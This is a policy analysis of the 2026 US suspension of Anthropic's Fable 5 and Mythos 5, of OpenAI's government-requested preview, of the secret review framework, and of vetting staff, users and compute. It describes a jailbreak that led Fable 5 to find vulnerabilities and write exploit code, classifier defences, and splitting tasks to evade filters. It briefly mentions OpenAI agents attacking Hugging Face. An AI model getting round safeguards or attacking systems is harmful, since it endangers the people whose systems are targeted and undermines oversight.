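On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small federal centre that tests frontier models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic had been doing similar work with the government for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even if a tester reports that a model is dangerous, the developer may still release it unless some other law applies.

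Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but abruptly backed out because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June. By then, lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

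Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director decides using a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would apparently not be covered.

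Developers can choose to have the government determine whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give officials access to it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, although news reports and law firms usually describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model before everyone else, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait much longer than a month to release a model publicly.

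The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This statement covers only that section, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department already had such powers over exports, and it used them ten days after the order.

### The letter of 12 June

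Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

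At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

The same firm links the letter to BIS's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to write a general rule first, and competitors with similar products are unaffected. Nvidia has received such letters about chips for China. BIS can send and withdraw them quickly, which is useful when it is unsure what policy it wants.

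Blocking only foreign nationals would have satisfied the order, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which establishes nationality. The company therefore turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Mythos 5 had only a few, well-known customers, but many of them presumably employed foreign nationals.

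An order aimed at foreigners thus took Fable 5 away from Americans, and Mythos 5 away from American companies that were using it to defend their own systems. Some customers objected, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access. Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find this faster than going to court. It probably is, but as a result Anthropic, the developer most affected, never asked a judge whether the order was lawful.

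### The dispute over the flaw

The letter cited national security but gave no details, so the public knows the government's reason mainly from Anthropic, which disputed it. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

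Anthropic replied that this was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It tested other models on the same material, including weaker ones of its own and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied to the whole industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

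Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. CAISI couldn't easily have said so in public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI that June to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order.

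A reasonable official could still have worried. Fable 5 is in effect Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If researchers had found one gap in the safeguards within days of the launch, there might be others. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, but argues that several layers of protection make one hard to find and let the company detect and stop attacks quickly. The two sides may well have agreed about the bug but disagreed about how much remaining risk was acceptable, the misunderstanding Leicht described between security officials and AI companies.

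This worry doesn't explain why the order restricted access by nationality. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, so a government concerned about Fable 5's safeguards should have wanted the model off the market until Anthropic fixed them. Officials may have cared mainly about foreign intelligence services, or they may have used export law because it was available, and export law restricts foreigners. The order did take the model off the market, but only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality. It isn't known whether the officials who wrote the letter foresaw this.

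Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and wanted to punish a company they disliked. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House, and the two sides were still in court. On 5 June, a week before the letter, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products.

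The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation against Anthropic, but two facts suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The government restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, only two weeks later. It also let Anthropic offer Fable 5 again in less than three weeks, which is lenient if the aim was to punish the company. However, Anthropic received a binding order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI received only a request. That difference might reflect the feud, or just that Fable 5 was already public and OpenAI's model was not.

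### What it took to get the models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

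The main technical change was a new classifier, a small automated system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the change inconvenienced ordinary programmers without making anyone much safer.

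Anthropic also promised that, for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the models and their safeguards and assign its own technical staff to work with the evaluators. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government testing and research. These promises go beyond the executive order's terms for companies that volunteer. Anthropic describes them as partly a continuation of earlier work, so outsiders can't tell how much of this resulted from the letter.

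The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposed scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer;
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

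On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two parts of the scale, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour. The last two scores would be less favourable. Anthropic's description makes the technique sound fairly simple, which would raise at least the score for how easily others could find it. A government that cared most about ease of discovery would rate the flaw as more serious than a company that cared most about added capability, even if they agreed on the facts. The scale would help them see where they disagree, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the four parts and what total justifies taking a model away.

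### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again. It had intended to release them to everyone. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. The Stack reported that Bloomberg had counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, so the total may have been somewhat higher.

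The request covered the whole series, including two cheaper models. OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber abilities for all three, and called the flagship, Sol, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its safety rules, but officials evidently wanted more caution than those rules required.

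OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

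No law forced OpenAI to wait those 12 days. In his article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the company was responding to an implicit threat, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said a short preview was the best way to get to a general release within weeks. Both explanations can be true, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight has good reason to believe that cooperation is the quickest way to market.

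That July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence for this is stronger for Anthropic, which says that it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations after the government approved, and that it was coordinating with officials about adding more organisations, including foreign ones. OpenAI says only that it told the government which partners were taking part. Officials may object to some of those partners, but that gives them less power than choosing the partners themselves.

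### An unpublished rulebook

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. It didn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Part of this secrecy is easy to defend. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model. If these were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the order doesn't classify the framework, which is supposed to set out procedures such as how officials protect a company's confidential information and how companies and officials choose the trusted partners. Publishing these procedures would reveal little. When asked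 about this, a White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Even the leading companies' involvement in the framework is unclear. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, but Semafor reported that they and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Perhaps the three had read an early draft but not the final text. Companies that weren't invited to the briefing knew even less, as did allied governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

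The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public wouldn't learn which companies the framework covered, which criteria evaluators would use or how they reached their decisions. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers arguably need the rules most, since they can't correct a misjudgement after publishing a model's weights.

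Conner objects that secret rules leave room for favouritism. A president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and refuse the other party's. He could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened, but Conner argues that under the present arrangement no outsider could find out. He accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

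Control of the testing is also in dispute. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the executive order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and gives the standards institute that houses CAISI a supporting role. It favours having CAISI lead the evaluations and defining each agency's job in law. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, now that the White House has asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

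The White House had not released its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

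### Was this licensing?

Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing. In an ordinary licensing system, a developer needs permission before release, an authority applies some standard, and releasing without permission brings a penalty. The American arrangement had all three for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, although the permission was informal, the standard was secret and the only known penalty was the letter to Anthropic. It lacked the usual protections for applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

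Herd's forecast was mostly right about these restrictions. He expected officials to rely on existing laws and companies to find polite requests hard to refuse. He imagined the requests coming first, with the law in the background, but in June the order came two weeks before the request to OpenAI and probably made that request more persuasive. He also expected states to want powerful AI for themselves while keeping it from others. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, while the company fights the Pentagon in court.

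The evidence is more mixed for Leicht's view that some part of each intervention usually survives, even when officials back down. The ban on foreigners did not survive, but Anthropic's promises of early access did, along with the framework under which the government sees the strongest models before other partners do. Whether this early access becomes a routine power to delay releases depends on how officials use it, which is hard to check because of the secrecy.

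Neither forecast accounts for how narrow the restrictions were. The government briefly controlled who could use finished models, but it did not restrict training. Chatham House criticizes this, arguing that restrictions just before release don't slow frontier development. A developer waiting for approval can keep working on the next model and use the current one internally. If the danger comes from what a company does with AI inside its own laboratory, as with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer, a check before release comes too late.

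It is just as easy to argue that the policy was inconsistent. The president withdrew an order in May and signed a similar one in June. His officials rejected licensing, then ten days later required a licence for a model whose safeguards the government had helped to test. Chatham House thinks these reversals are harmful because they confuse investors and discourage the international cooperation needed to address shared risks. It also sees competing motives behind them, including anxiety about China, uncertainty about what the models can do, and distrust between officials and developers.

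The June order, in which the Commerce Department barred British and Canadian citizens from using a chatbot, looks even stranger beside the department's policy on chips. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by that date, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia later halted its shipments of the H200 to China.

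Different officials probably made these two policies for different reasons, and the June letter was probably an improvised response to a report that alarmed someone. An administration with a single strategy might sell China chips a little behind the best, to keep it dependent on American hardware, while keeping the strongest models at home. But that strategy would explain only a ban on Chinese users, and this ban covered everyone without an American passport, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers and the foreign partners who were using Mythos to repair their systems.

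An agency can still act forcefully without a plan, because a developer has to obey a binding letter whether or not it fits a strategy. The American record up to the autumn suggests that coercion is easier for a state to start, and harder to sustain, than either side of the forecasting dispute assumed. One department sent the letter in one evening. A lasting ban on foreign users would have required Anthropic to verify the nationality of an enormous number of people, and an American company would have lost much of its foreign business.

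### After the summer

As of early December 2026, no later order against a particular American model is known. The September Accord that the leading companies signed relies on their own controls, and the main new restriction in November concerned rented computing power. Officials have also considered making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They hoped this would discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The government has thus been more willing to restrict foreign access to American models than to restrict American use of Chinese ones.

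Congress may settle some of this. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new ones. A group of business leaders has called for a legal power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Either proposal would replace some private negotiation with public rules, but neither had become law by the start of December.

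The lack of further known orders is weaker evidence of government restraint than it seems, because the public learns only of interventions that someone chooses to reveal. OpenAI disclosed the government's request in June, but a company that wanted to avoid annoying its regulator could comply with the next one quietly. The government may have intervened less since the summer, or it may have intervened more discreetly.

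The American experience is also unusual among states. The United States could switch off a frontier model because the company that ran it was American. Most governments have no such company to restrict, and they can lose access when another government acts. The European Union lost access this way in June, days after Anthropic had offered it Mythos. China has frontier developers, but it gives many of its instructions privately, so there is no comparable public record.

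The episode also did not test what happens when a company resists, because Anthropic complied within hours and OpenAI agreed to wait. A developer that sued at once, moved its servers abroad or published its weights before the letter arrived would have revealed much more about the limits of state power. The known flaw caused no reported harm, so the government's behaviour in June is weak evidence of how it would react to a disaster. The only binding order fell on a company that the administration was already fighting, so the motive could have been fear of the technology, dislike of the developer, or both. A similar order against a company on good terms with the White House would be much better evidence that fear alone is enough to prompt one.

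## Vetting people: nationality, trusted users and clearances

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 barred people from using Mythos 5 based on their nationality. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. A French engineer at a company on the list could then use the model Anthropic had been forbidden to give her the day before, without any new check on her background.

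A state or a developer can decide who gets access based on nationality or membership of an approved organisation. It can also investigate the individual or assess how dangerous the task is.

| Basis | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Citizens of rival states | Disloyal citizens and permanent residents; foreigners using someone else's account | Allies and foreign staff lose access; every user must prove their status |
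| Approved organisation | Unknown buyers and front companies | A dishonest employee or a stolen password at an approved organisation | Small and foreign organisations wait outside |
| Checks on the individual | Suspicious foreign ties, debts, past misconduct | People with clean records who change later | Months of delay and intrusion into private life |
| Risk of the task | Dangerous requests, whoever makes them | Dangerous work split into harmless-looking pieces | Legitimate work gets blocked; the company must log what people do |

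### A lab's foreign staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* set two conditions for when the deemed-export rule requires a licence. The employer must intend to release controlled technology to a foreign employee, and sending the same technology to that person's home country must require a licence. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) or people with refugee or asylum status. For everyone else, the home country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, so releasing technology to an Indian engineer who has since become a permanent resident of Britain counts as an export to Britain.

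The June letter relied on a similar definition. It therefore didn't cover green-card holders, though some reports said it barred everyone except US citizens.

It is often hard to say what counts as controlled technology in an AI lab. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that direct access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. But US export law no longer has an entry for weights, so such a release may not need a licence unless BIS demands one, as it did in June. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a model's answers can also be controlled information. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon might receive such an answer. The risk is higher for staff than for customers because internal models are usually more capable and have fewer safeguards.

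When a licence is required, the employer must apply for each person separately, submit a résumé and keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Existing exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for them.

American labs would lose a lot of talent under a strict nationality rule. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and another that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Many of these people have presumably become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would cover fewer of them than the figures imply.

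Nationality checks can also miss people an employer should worry about. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, he is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to him. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. A check of his immigration status would have cleared him, but a review of his foreign contacts might have found his contact with the royal, if the filing is accurate.

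Some American politicians still favour the simpler test of nationality. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). Just Security relays a report that, before the June executive order, officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Such a ban is appealing because employers already hold their workers' immigration papers and can apply it quickly.

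### Nationality checks on users

An online service has no such papers for its users. A passport wouldn't be enough either, because green-card holders have foreign passports but are still exempt. The service would need proof of citizenship or immigration status from every user, since anyone can claim to be American. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer never deals with them directly.

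Corporate customers would have to do some of the checking. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh advised American companies to find out which of their US staff could keep using a restricted model. A developer that receives a nationality order therefore has to build this whole vetting system or shut everyone out, as Anthropic did because it had only 90 minutes.

SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 came back on 1 July "following the introduction of a nationality-verification regime". This is probably wrong. Anthropic announced that the model would return to users globally and described the new classifier in detail without mentioning any nationality check. Commerce had lifted the controls by then, so the company no longer had a legal reason to check users' nationality.

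The trade site behind Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) had already withdrawn a similar story on 22 June. It had reported that Fable 5 was back, in some versions with nationality controls, but both models were still off when it withdrew the claim.

A change to Anthropic's privacy policy may have caused some of the confusion. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that from 8 July the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity. This applies only to consumer accounts, not to business customers or the developer platform. The company published the new policy on 8 June, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, four days before the government's letter. Checking identity is different from checking nationality, but a company that already collects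 identity documents could add a nationality rule more easily.

It is also doubtful that the deemed-export rule covers users of a hosted model. The rule applies to technology and to source code, the instructions that programmers write. It excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that someone chatting with Fable sees neither its code nor its weights. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because object code also allows laborious copying, and the rule still excludes it.

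The legal basis is therefore much firmer for employees who handle weights than for customers. The letter's other legal ground was an even narrower rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter applied the restriction to nationals of every country.

### Approved organisations and the labs' own programmes

Developers were choosing trusted users before the government did. Anthropic first opened Project Glasswing to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* lists launch partners including Apple, Cisco, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

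OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security researchers and companies fuller use of its models for defensive work, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would use another programme, Daybreak, to widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

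Approving organisations is efficient because a developer can cover thousands of engineers by signing one contract with the bank that employs them. The bank also has a reason to prevent misuse, since it could damage its reputation and lose access to a valuable service. It makes sense to start with companies whose software everyone else depends on, because fixing one flaw in that software protects millions of people.

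The developer then relies on each partner to choose and watch its own staff. A single careless administrator can let an outsider in, and the developer may see only a normal login from a trusted company. The method also favours large organisations. A small hospital may have weaker defences than JPMorganChase and need the help more, but it is less likely to know anyone at Anthropic. Including the Linux Foundation helps a little, since the hospital probably runs some software the foundation supports.

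### What the government offers to check

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the 5 June directive that told agencies to drop AI suppliers who restrict government use, also offered the industry help. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. That period ended on 3 October. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

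Those four words are all the memorandum contains about vetting AI companies' staff. It doesn't create a clearance for AI workers, name the jobs that need a check or require any company to take part. It also doesn't require the agencies to publish what they agree with a company. Its closing provisions give no one an enforceable right, so an engineer who lost a job because of an unfavourable check couldn't use the memorandum to challenge it.

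The offer could still be valuable, because a private employer can't see intelligence files and is subject to state laws written for ordinary hiring. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone to disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", according to Just Security.

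Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but the employee might never learn what the objection was. A case of mistaken identity or an accusation from a hostile former colleague could then end a career, so someone outside both the lab and the investigating agency would need to hear appeals.

AI companies are also protecting themselves by recruiting former intelligence officers, mostly for salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times. The former officers can spot attempts to recruit or blackmail an employee, which a check at the time of hiring can't do.

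### Could everyone get a clearance?

The official clearance system suggests how long thorough vetting would take. Applicants from industry waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs. Officials took 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance, one level down, took 197 days.

The government also advertises much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases in the previous quarter, but that covers only the investigation stage of the fastest 90% of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found a government-wide figure of 205 days from start to finish. Even these numbers are unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for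 Congress, found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

The main investigating agency had 100,696 cases pending in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 500 of them with access to the weights or unreleased models. It also has 50 approved partner organisations with 200 users each, and 100 million users in total. The lab's numbers are invented, but 100 million users is a conservative figure, since Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people used the product it withdrew in June.

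| Who needs a clearance | People | Compared with the pending cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the most sensitive access | 500 | 0.5% |
| All staff | 5,000 | 5% |
| Users at approved organisations | 10,000 | 10% |
| All users | 100 million | About 1,000 times as many |

The agency could easily clear the first group and could probably clear the next two, but it could not clear every user. Roughly four million people were eligible for access to US classified information in the late 2010s, when the intelligence director's office was publishing counts, and this one lab has 25 times as many users.

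For staff, the delay matters more than the numbers. A 243-day wait is about eight times as long as the government's 30-day preview of a new model, so a tester hired for one release might be cleared only in time for a later one. Memorandum 11 also orders agencies to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts for national security problems, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring such people in quickly enough for a crisis.

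US clearances also normally require citizenship. If a lab required them for work on its best models, it would bring back the nationality test and lose many researchers who had done nothing suspicious. A lighter check designed for AI work could be faster and open to foreigners, but someone would have to decide what it should cover.

### Matching the check to the task

In July 2026 Just Security proposed such a scheme, and urged the government to publish a framework for it. The proposal adapts the technology control plan, a document that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Its checks get stricter as the possible damage grows:

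- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists.
- Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons and hacking abilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts, such as regular travel, business ties and dealings with foreign officials.
- The few who could copy the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, including their finances, and continuous checks afterwards.

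The proposal also asks labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Logging who opened which file is enough at a chip company, but not at an AI lab, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

This is the most sensible of the available schemes, because it concentrates effort where one person could do the most harm and doesn't treat foreign birth as evidence of disloyalty. The idea comes from military export rules, which in some cases let a company judge foreign staff by their contacts instead of excluding them for their nationality. But the licensing rules would still apply, so a Chinese researcher with a clean record might still have to stay out of some weapons tests.

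It also assumes that a lab has separated its sensitive work from everything else. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the Indian Express that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. At a company like that, most engineers would belong in one of the stricter groups and the savings would disappear. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. But dividing up information slows research, and a former OpenAI researcher wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

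A developer can judge a user's request without knowing who the user is. Anthropic does this with classifiers that screen each request to Fable 5. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Unlike a nationality rule, this method treats American and Chinese criminals alike.

Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, and a patient attacker can divide a job into steps that each seem innocent. RUSI cites Anthropic's account that, in late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Filters can also block defenders, and programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber give those defenders a way to show who they are. A developer can therefore leave ordinary tasks open to everyone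 and ask for identification only when a request is dangerous, so most users need no vetting.

### The argument over secret criteria

Louise Marie Hurel's essay for RUSI objects to how governments and companies are making these choices. It calls the process securitisation, treating an issue as a security threat so urgent that it seems justified to take exceptional measures and let a few people decide. The June letter is a good example. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter before it went out, and that the law did not require a review.

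Hurel accepts that frontier AI raises real security problems and that there are reasonable arguments for giving some users more access than others. But she expects three bad effects if a few people set the terms of access in private.

One problem is fragmentation. Each lab defines its own levels of access, and some security researchers can't tell what kind of access they have or how freely they may test a model. The government adds the term "trusted partner", which Hurel considers a political label used in place of a technical one. The term doesn't specify whether the partner can use the model without safeguards, for how long, or for what purpose.

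She also warns that people outside the US could be excluded. When the US government decides who is trusted, they depend on its judgement, and the June shutdown showed them how quickly they could lose a model. She expects more of them to turn to national models and Chinese open weights. If they do, American vetting will cover a shrinking share of the people who use capable AI.

Hurel worries most about a government gaining control of companies, which she calls capture, though the term usually describes companies gaining control of their regulator. Without a common standard, each lab negotiates alone. A lab that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request, while a rival may welcome the same request because trusted partners get contracts. Both labs could cite a shared standard when officials ask for more. This is plausible, but if the government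 and the leading labs wrote the standard together, it could just as easily protect those labs from smaller competitors.

Officials can reply that some criteria stop working once attackers can read them. This applies to checks on people as well as to the classified tests of models. If the government published the pattern of travel that triggers an investigation, a spy would avoid that pattern. Telling a job candidate why investigators are worried might warn a foreign agent who has been meeting him.

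Hurel accepts that part of a framework may stay classified. The reply is a good reason to hide test questions and intelligence files, but a poor one for hiding who may apply, what counts against an applicant, how long a decision takes and who hears an appeal. The US government already makes this distinction for its own security clearances. It publishes the general factors that count against applicants, including foreign influence and money problems, but keeps the sensitive parts of the investigation secret. Spies can read those factors too, but the government has evidently decided that letting applicants know the rules is worth that risk.

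Formal standards take years to write, but new models arrive every few months. Hurel proposes agreeing on a minimum now, starting with common definitions of access and published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner trusted. This would help most with fragmentation, and perhaps with capture. It would help much less with exclusion. A published rule that admits only American organisations still shuts out a Dutch hospital, though the hospital would at least know in advance that it needed another model.

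## Vetting who may use large amounts of computing power

Checks on users and staff protect a model that already exists. A company that fails those checks can still try to train its own model if it can buy or rent enough chips. US law covered buying in 2022 but didn't clearly cover renting until November 2026.

### Rationing chips by country

In October 2023, a year after its first chip controls, BIS extended them to stop suppliers from sending advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS didn't say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it, and many companies assumed that it wasn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this mainly to data centres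 that served Chinese customers, and partly to middlemen who probably sent chips on to China.

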